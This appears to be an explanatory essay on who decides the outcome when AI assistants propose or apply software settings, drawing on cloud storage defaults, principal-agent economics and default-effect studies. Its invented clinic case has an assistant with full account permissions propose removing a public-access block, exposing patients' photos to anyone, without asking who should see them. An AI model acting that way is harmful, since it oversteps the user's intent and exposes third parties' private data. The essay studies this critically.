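# AI Assistants and User Settings: Whose Judgment Decides the Outcome

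## Settings, defaults and the parties who choose them

A configuration is the set of adjustable values that determine how a system behaves without changing its program. Each value is called a setting, or parameter, such as how bright a screen is, how many visitors a web server will handle at once, or which accounts may open a folder. People used to choose these values with the help of a manual or a search engine. Many now ask an AI assistant, a system that runs on a language model and advises users or acts for them. Some assistants will also make the change themselves. Microsoft's *Windows 11 is the home for AI on the PC* (2025) describes a feature of this kind, released in July 2025 for newer Windows machines. A person types what they want into the settings search box in ordinary words and gets a suggestion with a button to apply it. The company that made the software, the assistant and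 its maker, and the person who agreed to the change then all influence the final value.

### What a setting can decide

Many settings are matters of taste, but others control who can read a file, so security agencies take an interest in them. The glossary entry *configuration settings* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers any parameter of hardware, software or firmware that affects a system's security or functions. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-6* reproduces in part, includes file permissions, network ports and remote connections among these settings.

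*Configuration Design and Best Practices*, by Google's reliability engineers, divides a running system into software, data and configuration, and treats configuration as a series of questions for the user. Some questions, such as whom to bill, need an answer before anything works. For the rest, the designers can supply a default, the value that applies if nobody chooses another. A program can also calculate a default, for example by counting the processor cores of the machine it runs on and starting that many threads unless someone sets a different number. A Setting that takes little effort to change can still have large effects. The paper gives the example of one bad firewall rule that locks administrators out of their own system.

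Permission requests on a phone are usually short. The first time an app tries to access a person's contacts or photos, the iPhone shows a request with an explanation, and the person allows or refuses it. The request covers one app and one kind of data, and it appears when the answer matters. Apple's *Control access to information in apps on iPhone* explains where to change the answer later.

An administrator of Apache, a program that sends web pages to browsers, gets no such prompt. Apache's settings are in text files, and one of the most important, which controls access to files, is easy to overlook. According to the manual that Debian distributes with the program, Apache can serve any file it can reach through its normal mapping of web addresses to folders unless the administrator changes this. In the manual's example, one misplaced link to the top of the disk would let visitors browse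 the entire file system. To prevent this, the administrator can add three lines that deny access to everything, then more lines that open only the folders that should be public. A rule elsewhere in the configuration can still override the denial, so reading those three lines alone is not enough to tell which files visitors can read.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, keeps customers' files in containers called buckets, in a service named S3. New buckets do not allow public access, as AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains, but a customer can write an access rule that does. Block Public Access, a group of four switches, can override rules that grant public access. Two switches deal with access control lists, an older way of granting permission, and two with bucket policies, the newer way. In each pair, one switch rejects new public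 grants and the other stops existing ones from taking effect. The switches do not change the rules themselves, so if someone removes the block from a bucket with a public rule, its files become public again. A bucket without such a rule stays private until somebody writes one.

Some software has more settings than most people could keep track of. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, a 2015 paper by Xu, Jin and colleagues, reports more than 550 parameters in version 2.4 of Apache and 461 in the MySQL 5.6 database. Hadoop MapReduce, a program for processing large data sets, went from 17 parameters in 2006 to 173 in 2013. These counts are old and concern software that professionals run, but they help show why people might want to ask an assistant about settings.

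### Who has a say

The vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the product, acts first. It decides which settings exist, what their defaults are and which ones a customer may change. It also publishes advice. Vendor best practice means the settings that a product's maker or a standards body recommends for the general case, which may not match a particular user's. AWS's *ACCT.08*, guidance for start-ups, advises customers with no present or future use for a public bucket to turn on the public-access block for their whole account.

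Advice of this kind can become a default. AWS added Block Public Access in 2018 and later recommended it as a best practice. In April 2023, as AWS's *Heads-Up* announced, the company switched it on for every new bucket. Until then, buckets created in the web console had the block on by default, but those created with a script did not.

Standards bodies write recommendations for products they do not make. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), for example, publishes long lists of them. Tenable's *CIS Apache HTTP Server 2.2 Benchmark v3.5.0 Level 1*, a security company's version of one list, advises administrators of an older Apache release to deny access to the filesystem's root directory. Its rationale matches the warning in Apache's own manual almost word for word, so an assistant that finds the advice in both places has found only one independent opinion.

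The assistant's maker influences its decisions before any conversation starts. OpenAI uses what it calls a chain of command to decide which instructions apply in a given situation, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the same framework covers how a model should fill in details the user left out. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists the parties Claude should help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. A cloud company whose settings Claude changes is on that list only if it is also an operator.

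Makers also set defaults. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for Claude Code, its programming agent, on individual and team plans. An automated check now reviews each action before the agent takes it, where previously the user had to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also explains how administrators can set a different default for their staff. An October update extended the new default to most of the company's other apps.

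The assistant decides which setting to change, what value to propose, and whether to ask a question first. A setting that it proposes, or applies only with the user's consent, is a recommendation.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as the entity, "human or AI", that issues the initial request, so the user need not be a person. A person might ask a general assistant for help, and that assistant might pass the storage problem to a specialised agent, whose user is then another program. This puts one more program between the change and the person who knows who should see the files.

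Many users work for an organisation that sets its own rules. Since November 2025, AWS customers with many accounts have been able to enforce the public-access block across all of them with a single policy, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025). If the bucket, account and organisation settings differ, S3 applies the strictest. When an organisation enforces the block, a bucket therefore stays closed to the public even if an employee removes the block from that bucket.

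Third parties bear the effects of these settings but have no say in them. Red Access, an Israeli security firm, reported 380,000 publicly reachable apps and other assets that people had built with AI coding tools from four companies. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) lists examples of the exposed material, including conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children and a hospital's summaries of doctor-patient conversations. The researchers said some of the tools made apps public unless users changed the setting.

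Replit's chief executive replied that public apps are supposed to be reachable and that users can make an app private with one click. Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had published them on purpose. The larger figure is Red Access's own and must include many apps that should be public, though Axios confirmed several of the exposures itself. Even if the companies are right about every setting, the patients at the children's facility did not choose the tool or its default.

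One company can hold several of these roles. Microsoft makes Windows, publishes the advice on its settings and supplies the small language model behind the agent that suggests changes to them. In a very small business the user and the organisation may be the same person.

### Three ways an assistant takes part

An assistant can answer a question, write a configuration file or apply a change itself. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), Azure Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft's cloud, gives guidance, generates scripts and code, and performs tasks such as modifying a deployment after the user approves them.

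If the assistant only answers, the user still has to find the setting and change it. Doing so takes them through the vendor's screens and any warnings on them, and gives them time to reconsider.

An assistant can take more of the work off the user by writing a file. Cloud customers often practise infrastructure as code, which means they keep files that describe cloud resources and their settings, and a tool creates the resources from those files. Terraform is a common one. SpectralOps' *Ensure that S3 Buckets are configured with 'Block public access (bucket settings)'* shows the S3 block in Terraform's format, with each switch on its own line and set to "true". If an assistant writes "false" on one of those lines, that switch goes off the next time someone runs the tool. The user can read the file first. Microsoft's *Agents (preview) in Azure Copilot* explains that customers can also send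 Azure Copilot's files to a shared code repository as a proposed change, so a colleague can read them too. But the same file can create many buckets, and any mistake in it goes into all of them.

An agent is an assistant that carries out changes itself, for example by editing files or running commands. Products differ in what they leave to the user. According to Microsoft's *Exploring Windows Settings*, the Windows agent only suggests a setting; the user has to select Apply and can undo the change. Azure Copilot's agents take no action without approval. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode, in which the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews the actions instead of the user.

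*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface whose function is to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf. That definition would exclude a chatbot that only answers questions. A wider definition is more convenient for discussing settings, because a file ends up just as exposed if a user changes its settings by hand on a chatbot's bad advice.

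What an agent can do depends on its permissions, which are often the same as the user's. Directions on Microsoft points out that Azure Copilot can access only data the user can already see. This is a real limit when the user is an employee with narrow rights, but hardly one when the user owns a small business and can usually change anything in the account.

### The clinic

An invented case shows how these parties meet over a single setting. Its cloud provider works as AWS does.

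A two-person clinic keeps patient photos in a new storage bucket, and the owner wants patients to see their own photos on the clinic's website. The site links to the photos by plain web address, but the bucket blocks outside requests, so patients see empty frames. The owner tells an AI assistant that patients' photos don't load. The assistant, which can make changes in the clinic's cloud account, proposes removing the provider's public-access block and adding a rule that lets anyone read the bucket. The owner clicks yes, and the photos become visible to anyone on the internet.

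Another repair would have worked and kept the bucket private. The owner of a private file can create a link that permits a download for a limited time. According to AWS's *Sharing objects with presigned URLs*, the limit is 12 hours for a link created in the web console and seven days for one created from the command line. Programs can create these links too, so the clinic's website could have checked which patient had logged in and issued links to that patient's photos, valid for a few minutes. This is more work, since someone has to alter the website, and anyone who gets hold of a link can use it until it expires.

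| Choice | Who made it | What else was open |
|---|---|---|
| Block public access on new buckets | Cloud provider | Leave the block off, as AWS did before 2023 for buckets that scripts created |
| Allow customers to remove the block | Cloud provider | Forbid removal, or add a waiting period |
| Link to the photos by plain web address | Whoever built the clinic's website | Links that expire |
| Leave the account-wide block off | The owner, acting for the clinic | Turn it on, as AWS advises customers who need no public storage |
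| Let the assistant use the owner's full permissions | The owner | An account with narrower rights |
| Have the assistant ask before it changes access | The assistant's maker | An automated check, or a fuller warning |
| Report the fault without mentioning who should see the photos | The owner, as user | Add that each patient should see only their own |
| Treat the fault as a reason to open the bucket | The assistant | Ask who should see the photos, or propose expiring links |
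| Accept the proposal | The owner, as user | Refuse, or ask what the change would do |

The patients made none of these choices, and neither did the owner's colleague, who never saw the proposal. If the account-wide block had been on, the photos would have stayed private even after the owner approved the proposal, because the stricter setting applies. But the pictures would still have failed to load, and the assistant might well have proposed removing that block too.

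## Having the right to decide and actually deciding

The clinic's owner accepted a proposal from the assistant that they could have refused, so in one sense the owner decided to make the photos public. But the owner did not come up with the idea of removing the block, had no alternative to compare it with, and may not have realised that strangers would be able to see them. Saying that a party "sets the outcome" can mean that it has the right to decide, that its judgment makes the difference to the result, or that it decides for reasons it understands. In the clinic's case, which party set the outcome depends on which of these is meant.

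### Three senses of setting the outcome

The owner has the right to decide, within the cloud provider's limits. The assistant has technical permission to change the bucket, but not the right to decide who may see images of patients. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, treats authority as specific to each action. An owner's right to choose the website's layout, for example, does not include the right to publish a photo of a patient's face.

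One way to test whether a party's judgment made the difference is to ask whether the result would have changed if that party had judged differently. This owner was ready to accept anything that made the photos load. If the assistant had proposed expiring links, the owner would have accepted them, and the photos would have stayed private. Given the owner's attitude, then, the result depended on the assistant's choice. But the result would also have changed if the assistant had made the same proposal and the owner had asked who else could open the files, or if the provider had forbidden customers to remove the block.

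The test therefore seldom identifies a single party, and asking how likely each party was to judge differently is more useful. An owner who knew nothing about storage rules was unlikely to object, but the assistant could easily have proposed something else.

Deciding for reasons one understands is more demanding. Understanding a setting means being able to say what it does, when it should be different and how to undo it. In the clinic case, nobody made the decision knowing both what the rule did and what it was supposed to do. The owner knew why patients should see their photos but not what the new rule did. The assistant could probably have explained the rule and how to reverse it, but nobody had told it that each patient should see only their own pictures, so even if a language model can understand reasons, it lacked the most important one.

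If the bucket had held pictures of the waiting room and the owner had known that anyone could view them, the owner would have clicked the same button and would have been the one deciding in all three senses.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include shareholders who have little control over their board, and executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too far apart. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to management, where an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off.

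In the model, put the user in the place of the boss and the assistant in that of the subordinate. Several settings are possible, and they look alike until someone investigates. At least one is bad enough that nobody would want to pick at random. The user finds out which setting is best with probability E, at a cost g(E) in time and effort. The assistant finds a setting to propose with probability e. An informed user picks the best setting, which is worth B. An uninformed user accepts the assistant's proposal, which also suits the user with probability a. (Aghion and Tirole allow for partly suitable proposals; here a proposal is worth either B or nothing.) If neither party finds anything, the setting stays as it was, which is worth nothing. The user's expected payoff is then

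EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E)

The middle term covers the cases in which the user accepts a proposal without knowing whether it is right. The probability of such cases, (1 − E)e, is the assistant's real authority.

In the original, a is less than 1 because the subordinate has their own interests, such as a better career. An assistant's proposal can be wrong simply because the assistant lacks information about what the user wants. The clinic's owner could have raised a by adding one sentence about who should see the photos.

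The user chooses how much to check. According to Aghion and Tirole, a boss checks more when more is at stake, and less when the subordinate finds answers more often or shares the boss's aims. As an example, let B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2, so that each further step towards certainty is harder than the last. The user then does best with E = 1 − ea. This example holds e fixed, although in Aghion and Tirole's model a subordinate makes less effort when the boss interferes more. With a = 0.8, a weaker and a stronger assistant compare as follows.

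| | Weaker assistant (e = 0.5) | Stronger assistant (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user knows the best setting, E | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Assistant's real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Suitable setting adopted | 76% | 82% |
| Unsuitable setting adopted | 4% | 14% |
| No change | 20% | 4% |
| Cost of checking | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| User's payoff | 0.58 | 0.79 |

With the stronger assistant, the user adopts more than three times as many unsuitable settings and is still better off. About 0.15 of the 0.21 rise in payoff comes from effort saved on checking, and only the small remainder comes from better results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which models people who work with AI advice, reaches a related result: someone may rationally accept the advice even when they would more likely be right on their own, because overriding it takes effort.

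The user has the same formal authority in both columns, but it matters less often with the stronger assistant. A user who knows nothing and accepts whatever the assistant proposes would get the same result unless the assistant has found nothing or the wrong thing. That happens in 36% of cases with the weaker assistant and 6% with the stronger one.

The rise in unsuitable settings occurs because the assistant finds more answers but not better ones. If a rises to 0.95 along with e, unsuitable settings fall back to about 4%, and the assistant's real authority increases to 0.86.

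*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking differently. The AI always produces a draft, and a worker who knows its error rate checks until the expected benefit of another minute no longer justifies the time. As the AI improves, the worker checks less, but the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same until the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. After that, errors fall as the AI improves. In both models, people check less when the assistant is better, but the effect on the number of bad settings depends on whether the assistant has become better at finding something that works or at finding what suits the user.

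Real authority is hard to measure, because people approve good proposals whether or not they understand them. In the worked example, an informed user approves the 80% of proposals that suit them, and an uninformed user approves them all. Someone counting approvals would see the rate rise from 88% with the weaker assistant to 95% with the stronger one, but would not see that the share of approvals the user gives without being informed rises from 45% to 80%. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect bosses to reject.

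Courts still sometimes have to look past formal authority. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, but the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when SCHUFA's score was too low. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not owe her one and the lender would generally not have the information. The ruling interprets one article of data protection law, about decisions that significantly affect a person, and does not deal with software settings. But an owner who approves a storage rule without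 understanding it is in much the same position as the lender, and could not tell a patient why the rule was right.

### Losses the user misjudges, misses or passes on

So far, the only harm from an unsuitable setting has been the missed benefit. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that an uninformed boss loses all influence only because even a proposal that suits the subordinate better is no worse than doing nothing. An unsuitable setting is often worse than doing nothing. Suppose it causes a loss L. An uninformed user who accepts a proposal then gains B with probability a and loses L with probability 1 − a, so accepting blindly is better than doing nothing only if aB is greater than (1 − a)L. With a = 0.8 and B = 1, L must be below 4. Publishing patients' photos could easily do more than four times as much harm as a working gallery does good.

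If L is too large, the user can refuse or ask for evidence first. The same footnote describes a boss who knows nothing about the projects but still uses the right to say no, approving a proposal only after the subordinate has shown that it is not the harmful one. This method requires hard information, the economists' term for information the other party can verify. The clinic's owner could have asked for some without learning anything about bucket policies. For instance, the assistant could have tried the new rule on a bucket with one harmless picture, and the owner could have opened the picture's web address in a browser where nobody was logged in. If the picture had appeared, the owner would have known that strangers could see it too.

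All of this assumes that the user knows a and L. Suppose the user of the stronger assistant believes a is 0.95 when it is 0.8. The chance that the user is informed drops from 0.24 to about 0.10, and unsuitable settings rise from 14% to 17%. As long as L is zero, the payoff falls only from 0.79 to 0.78, so the user has little reason to notice the mistake.

Misjudging how often the AI errs wastes more time when missed errors do damage. In an example by Lijo, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one, and each missed error leads to ten hours of lost time later. Suppose the worker believes that the AI errs ten times less often than it does. If more than about 8.5% of its drafts are wrong, the worker still does some checking and saves about 12 minutes per task before missed errors are counted, but ends up 33.5 minutes worse off after they are. If the worker instead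 trusts the AI ten times too little, the loss is only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers that checked figures in short financial briefs. When the reviewer was told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was a language model given its costs in a prompt, so the experiment is evidence for the mechanism but not for how a clinic owner would behave. It may apply more directly to products in which a second model reviews an agent's actions.

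A user may also overlook L altogether. If the user in the worked example chooses E as if L were zero but still bears the real loss, the stronger assistant leaves them worse off than the weaker one when L is greater than 2. That threshold is half the value at which accepting proposals unchecked stops being worthwhile. With L at 3, for example, a user who knew about the loss would check more often but would still be right to accept a proposal they had not checked. A user who does not know about it checks too little, and accepts unsuitable settings more often as the assistant gets better at finding answers.

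In a case that didn't involve AI, a hospital group went a year without noticing that a default setting had exposed its patients' files. St. Joseph Health, which runs hospitals in California, New Mexico and Texas, bought a server to store files for a government programme. The server came with a file-sharing application whose default settings let anyone on the internet open the files. According to JD Supra, the files stayed open from February 2011 into February 2012 and contained patients' names and details such as blood pressure. Becker's Hospital Review's *St. Joseph Health to pay $2M HIPAA settlement* puts the number of patients at 31,800. Nothing would have looked wrong to the group's staff, since the server did what they had bought it for.

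The group eventually paid a settlement of $2,140,500, according to the US health department's notice *$2.14 million HIPAA settlement underscores importance of managing security risk* (2016). But the settlement came more than four years after the exposure ended, and it did not make the records private again.

A calculation that counts only the user's payoff leaves out harm to others, such as the patients' loss. If others bear a loss L, the user in the table still gains 0.21 from the stronger assistant and has no selfish reason to check more, but the expected harm to others rises from 0.04L to 0.14L. When L is above about 2, the added harm exceeds the user's gain.

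*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how this can happen between an employee and an employer even if the employee judges the AI correctly. In the paper's standard example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker values success at 8 and failure at −6, and the employer values them at 14 and −12. The employer's payoff is also reduced by 0.3 of the worker's effort. If the worker cannot detect the AI's errors and doing the task by hand takes effort valued at 3, working by hand gives the worker a payoff of 1.5 and the employer 6.6. Handing the task to the AI unchecked raises the worker's payoff to 3.1 and lowers the employer's to 4.9, so it is rational for the worker to delegate even though the AI is worse at the task.

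Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in how well people detect errors can suddenly move them from careful checking to none. When the researchers let workers overestimate the AI's success rate at 70%, a wider range of workers harm the employer by using AI. Underestimating it at 60% reduces the harm but also reduces the gains of workers who would have checked well.

Letting the assistant act first and reversing its mistakes later may avoid some of these problems. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The boss gives up the right to approve projects in advance but can still stop one that is running. Stopping it has a cost, so the boss does so only if the loss is large enough. This works well for screen brightness and many other settings that take a second to change back. It works less well for the photos, because the owner can restore the block in a minute but can't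 retrieve copies that strangers have already downloaded.

### Delegating as a decision

A defender of the user's authority can reply that a user who accepts a proposal unchecked is still exercising judgment. In the model the user chooses E, and a user who sets it at 0.24 has decided that more checking is not worth the trouble. Sunstein (2014) argues more generally in *Choosing Not to Choose* that people short of time or knowledge often want somebody they trust to choose for them, for example about health or retirement plans. Insisting that they choose anyway can be paternalistic, because it overrides their real preference. Whether they should choose for themselves depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how harmful errors would be, though Sunstein also counts the value of learning, which can favour making the choice oneself.

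The reply is right about many settings. Suppose a photographer wants a public gallery, has seen the assistant handle dozens of small changes well, and tells it to put the pictures online however it likes. The photographer knows roughly how reliable the assistant is and what could go wrong, and would bear any loss. The photographer's judgment seems to have played a part in the result, even though the assistant picked the storage rule.

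The reply that the owner chose to delegate is much weaker for the clinic. The owner meant to hand over the repair of some broken images, but the assistant's proposal also settled who could look at the patients. A decision to delegate covers what the person meant to hand over, and perhaps what they should have expected to come with it, but not every question the assistant answers along the way. The patients, who stood to lose most, had not delegated anything to the assistant.

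The owner also had little basis for estimating a, since people learn how far to trust an assistant partly by checking its work. Lijo calculates how many drafts a worker must check without finding an error before it is reasonable to stop checking. With the costs in his example, the worker must check 352 drafts, all on the same kind of task. A clinic may change who can open its storage only once in several years, so its owner would have to rely on other people's tests of the assistant, as patients rely on a doctor's training. The question of when such reliance is reasonable is a question about deference.

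In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe tracing, the idea that a person may be responsible for an outcome without meeting the usual conditions at the moment of acting, provided they met them earlier. Drunk drivers are the familiar case, since they chose to drink while they could still think clearly. In the same way, the clinic's owner might answer for having given the assistant full permissions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that a machine is under meaningful human control only if its actions are traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it, a condition quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians. A user who knows what an assistant may do, and what harm it could cause, can meet that condition without checking each setting. The clinic's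 owner did not meet it, having taken the assistant for a repair tool, though somebody at the assistant's maker might have.

Even when a user has good reason to delegate a setting, the assistant still chooses the particular value. If someone asks the photographer why the gallery uses one storage rule and not another, the photographer can truthfully say only that the assistant chose it and has been reliable before. That is a reason to trust the assistant, but it doesn't explain why the rule is a good one. Aghion and Tirole draw a similar distinction between a boss who approves a subordinate's proposal without knowing enough to judge it and one who has judged the proposal and could overrule it, but lets it stand because the matter is minor.

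The reply also holds only if someone actually made a decision. A user who compares an assistant's manual and automatic modes and picks the automatic one has chosen to delegate. Someone who has the automatic mode because it was the default may never have considered whether to delegate.

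## Defaults: why the preset option usually stands

A user who never opens an assistant's permission menu works in the mode its maker preselected. People also leave many other presets unchanged, and researchers have measured how often they do so with pensions, organ donation, insurance and search engines. Little of this work concerns software settings, and even less concerns settings that an AI assistant proposes. Whether the findings apply to such settings depends largely on why people keep presets.

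### Effort, endorsement and the reference point

Suppose a phone app sends usage data to its maker unless the phone's owner turns this off. Leaving it on takes no effort, but turning it off means finding the switch and perhaps working out what the data are for. If effort explains why owners keep the preset, more of them should keep it when the switch is three menus deep than when the app prompts them to choose on its first screen.

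Owners may also read the preset as advice, assuming the maker chose what suits most people. If so, a default should influence them less when they distrust whoever set it, and not at all when they know a coin toss decided it.

Another explanation is that people compare the alternatives with what they already have. Someone whose app shares data sees turning sharing off as losing some features, while someone whose app keeps data private sees turning sharing on as losing some privacy. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so both keep their current setting. If so, a default should be stronger the more it looks like the status quo. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, cite a study in which merely labelling a policy the status quo made it more attractive.

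### How strong defaults are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Every study compared people who would get an option unless they declined it with people who would get it only if they asked. On average, the preset raised uptake by d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a d of 0.68 would correspond to two groups of men whose average heights differ by nearly 5 centimetres. For yes-or-no choices, people took the option about 27 percentage points more often when it was preset.

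The average is a poor guide to any one default because the results vary widely. Forty-six of the 58 studies found a clearly positive effect, ten found no clear effect and two found the opposite effect. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of this variation, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between the studies. For example, defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices.

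To find out why, two coders rated how likely each study's design was to trigger each mechanism. Each extra point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an effect about 0.32 standard deviations larger. Studies in which the preset looked like the status quo had effects about 0.31 standard deviations larger. Effort made no measurable difference, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because the coders were judging from descriptions of the studies and few of the researchers had deliberately made switching harder for some people than for others. Outside the laboratory, the effort needed to switch can vary widely. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

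An experiment in Afghanistan separated the mechanisms more directly. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned 949 employees of a phone company to save either 5% of their salary or nothing unless they chose otherwise. Two months later, those who started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving. An employer would have had to match 50% of employees' contributions to get the same effect. Yet the employees knew a lottery had set their default, so they had little reason to take it as advice, and they could change it with a text message.

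Blumenstock and colleagues found that reminders had no significant effect on whether people switched from the default. A consultation that included help calculating how much they would save at different rates did get people to switch. The researchers conclude that people kept putting off the work of thinking the decision through. Making the switch easier to reach would not have removed that mental effort.

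Time to think can weaken a default, at least in experiments. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found a large advantage for the preset when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. The Afghan employees had two months, yet most kept the default. The results probably differ because people in an experiment have nothing else to do with the extra time, while employees can put off thinking about their savings. Most people deciding on a software setting can also put off the decision.

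People are also unreliable judges of whether a preset influenced them. *Defaults* (2024) reports on a game in which players drew on a shared resource, some of whom saw a suggested amount. The researchers asked these players afterwards whether the suggestion had affected their choices. Those who said no had still chosen differently from players who never saw a suggestion. The comparison is imperfect because the players who said no were a self-selected group, but a company that wants to know whether its presets steer people should compare what people do under different presets instead of asking them.

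### What happens to the effect over time

Retirement saving is the best-known success of defaults. According to an early presentation of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2019), about half of new employees take part in a workplace plan after a year if they have to sign up, compared with more than 90% if their employer enrols them and lets them opt out. Higher participation does not necessarily mean that employees end up with more money.

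Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine US firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The policies raised saving by 2.6% of income when judged by the methods of earlier studies, which looked at the first year and assumed that most people would accept the increases. The long-run rise was 0.6% of income, both overall and at the four firms that had introduced only automatic enrolment. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

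Much of the difference arises because employees without automatic enrollment signed up later or raised their contributions faster. Many people also refused the yearly increases. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third. The rest of the shortfall arises because, in the American pension system, people who change jobs often forfeit part of the employer's contribution, and they withdraw 42% of the money in their accounts. Those losses reduce the benefit of the policy, but they aren't evidence that the default had less influence on what people chose.

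Choukhmane (2025), the published version of the same retirement study, found a similar pattern in more than 100 US plans. Automatic enrolment had a large effect after 12 months, but by 36 months the average gain was modest. Choukhmane estimates that a cost of about $250 for making a change could explain why people stay at the default. Earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars because it seemed that only a very high cost could make people pass up so much money. In a summary of the work, Choukhmane explains the lower estimate by noting that people who do not save this year can save more later, so waiting costs them less than it appears to, and a small obstacle is enough to make them wait.

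People also leave a default sooner if it takes a lot from them. One firm preset contributions at 12% of income, much higher than usual. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that only a quarter of the firm's employees were still at that rate after a year. With lower defaults, about half stay.

Few software settings let people catch up in this way. A saver can make up for a lost year by contributing more, but keeping a folder extra private does not undo a year in which it was public. Whether people notice the setting also matters. A high contribution rate shows up in every pay packet, and the clinic's owner noticed the public-access block because it kept the photos from loading. But St. Joseph Health's open file server went unnoticed for a year. Users are therefore likely to drop a default that is too strict for them fairly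 quickly, and to keep one that is too loose for years.

### Sign-in rules and search engines

Microsoft has set a default for how an organisation's staff prove who they are, which is one of the most important settings an organisation has. Since October 2019, new customers of its cloud sign-in service have started with a package called security defaults. The package includes a requirement for multifactor authentication, in which a person confirms a sign-in by a second means, such as an app on their phone. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that security defaults protected more than 30 million organisations, and that these had 80% less compromise than the overall population of customers. Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, added that most customers leave the package on.

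There is good reason to think the package helps, but the 80% figure does not come from an experiment. Newer organisations had the package automatically, while older ones had it only if somebody turned it on. Newer organisations may well also have fewer forgotten accounts and less old software that cannot handle modern sign-in. Customers could turn the package off or, if they had more elaborate needs, replace it with their own rules, so the protected group consists largely of organisations that the package suited.

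The figure is, if anything, too low, because the overall population used for comparison includes the protected organisations. If they made up half of it, for example, their rate of compromise would be about 89% below that of the other half. Changing the comparison group would not, however, correct for the differences between the organisations.

Even a perfect comparison of protected and unprotected organisations would measure only the effect of the sign-in rules. Measuring the effect of the default also requires knowing how many organisations would have adopted the rules without it. Microsoft could have found out in 2022, when it began extending the package to older customers who had never changed their security settings, by choosing at random which of them got it first. Instead it started with the organisations it considered a good fit. That makes sense for a company trying to avoid locking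 people out, but it means the effect of the default is still unknown.

Under the 2022 rules, administrators could refuse the security defaults package, and their staff had 14 days to register for multifactor authentication. Gupta (2024), in *Update to security defaults*, announced the end of that grace period. The package is still a default for administrators, who can switch it off, but while it is on, employees must register to sign in.

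*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on another piece of software, the browser's search engine. The researchers recruited 2,354 people in the United States, almost all of them Google users, and recorded their desktop searches with a browser extension. When they required some Google users to choose a search engine and guided them through the change, only 1.2% moved to Bing. On its own, this result suggests that the default hardly mattered, since nearly everyone chose to keep Google.

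The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody asked them to switch back or to stay. Of those who accepted, 60% were still using Bing two weeks later, and 46% were after two months. Among the people who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back. From these and other results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs are negligible but that 34% of users are persistently inattentive to the choice.

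A default therefore kept some people with a search engine they did not prefer, and introduced others to one they turned out to like. The second effect suggests that asking people to confirm a preset is a limited test of what they prefer, because people who have used only one option can't compare it with another. Many users know little even about the settings they already have. Liu, Andersen and colleagues cite earlier research that found people were often unaware of their phone permission settings, and sometimes uncomfortable with them. Their paper, *Follow My Recommendations*, describes a permissions assistant that predates today's language models.

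### Whether a recommendation is a default

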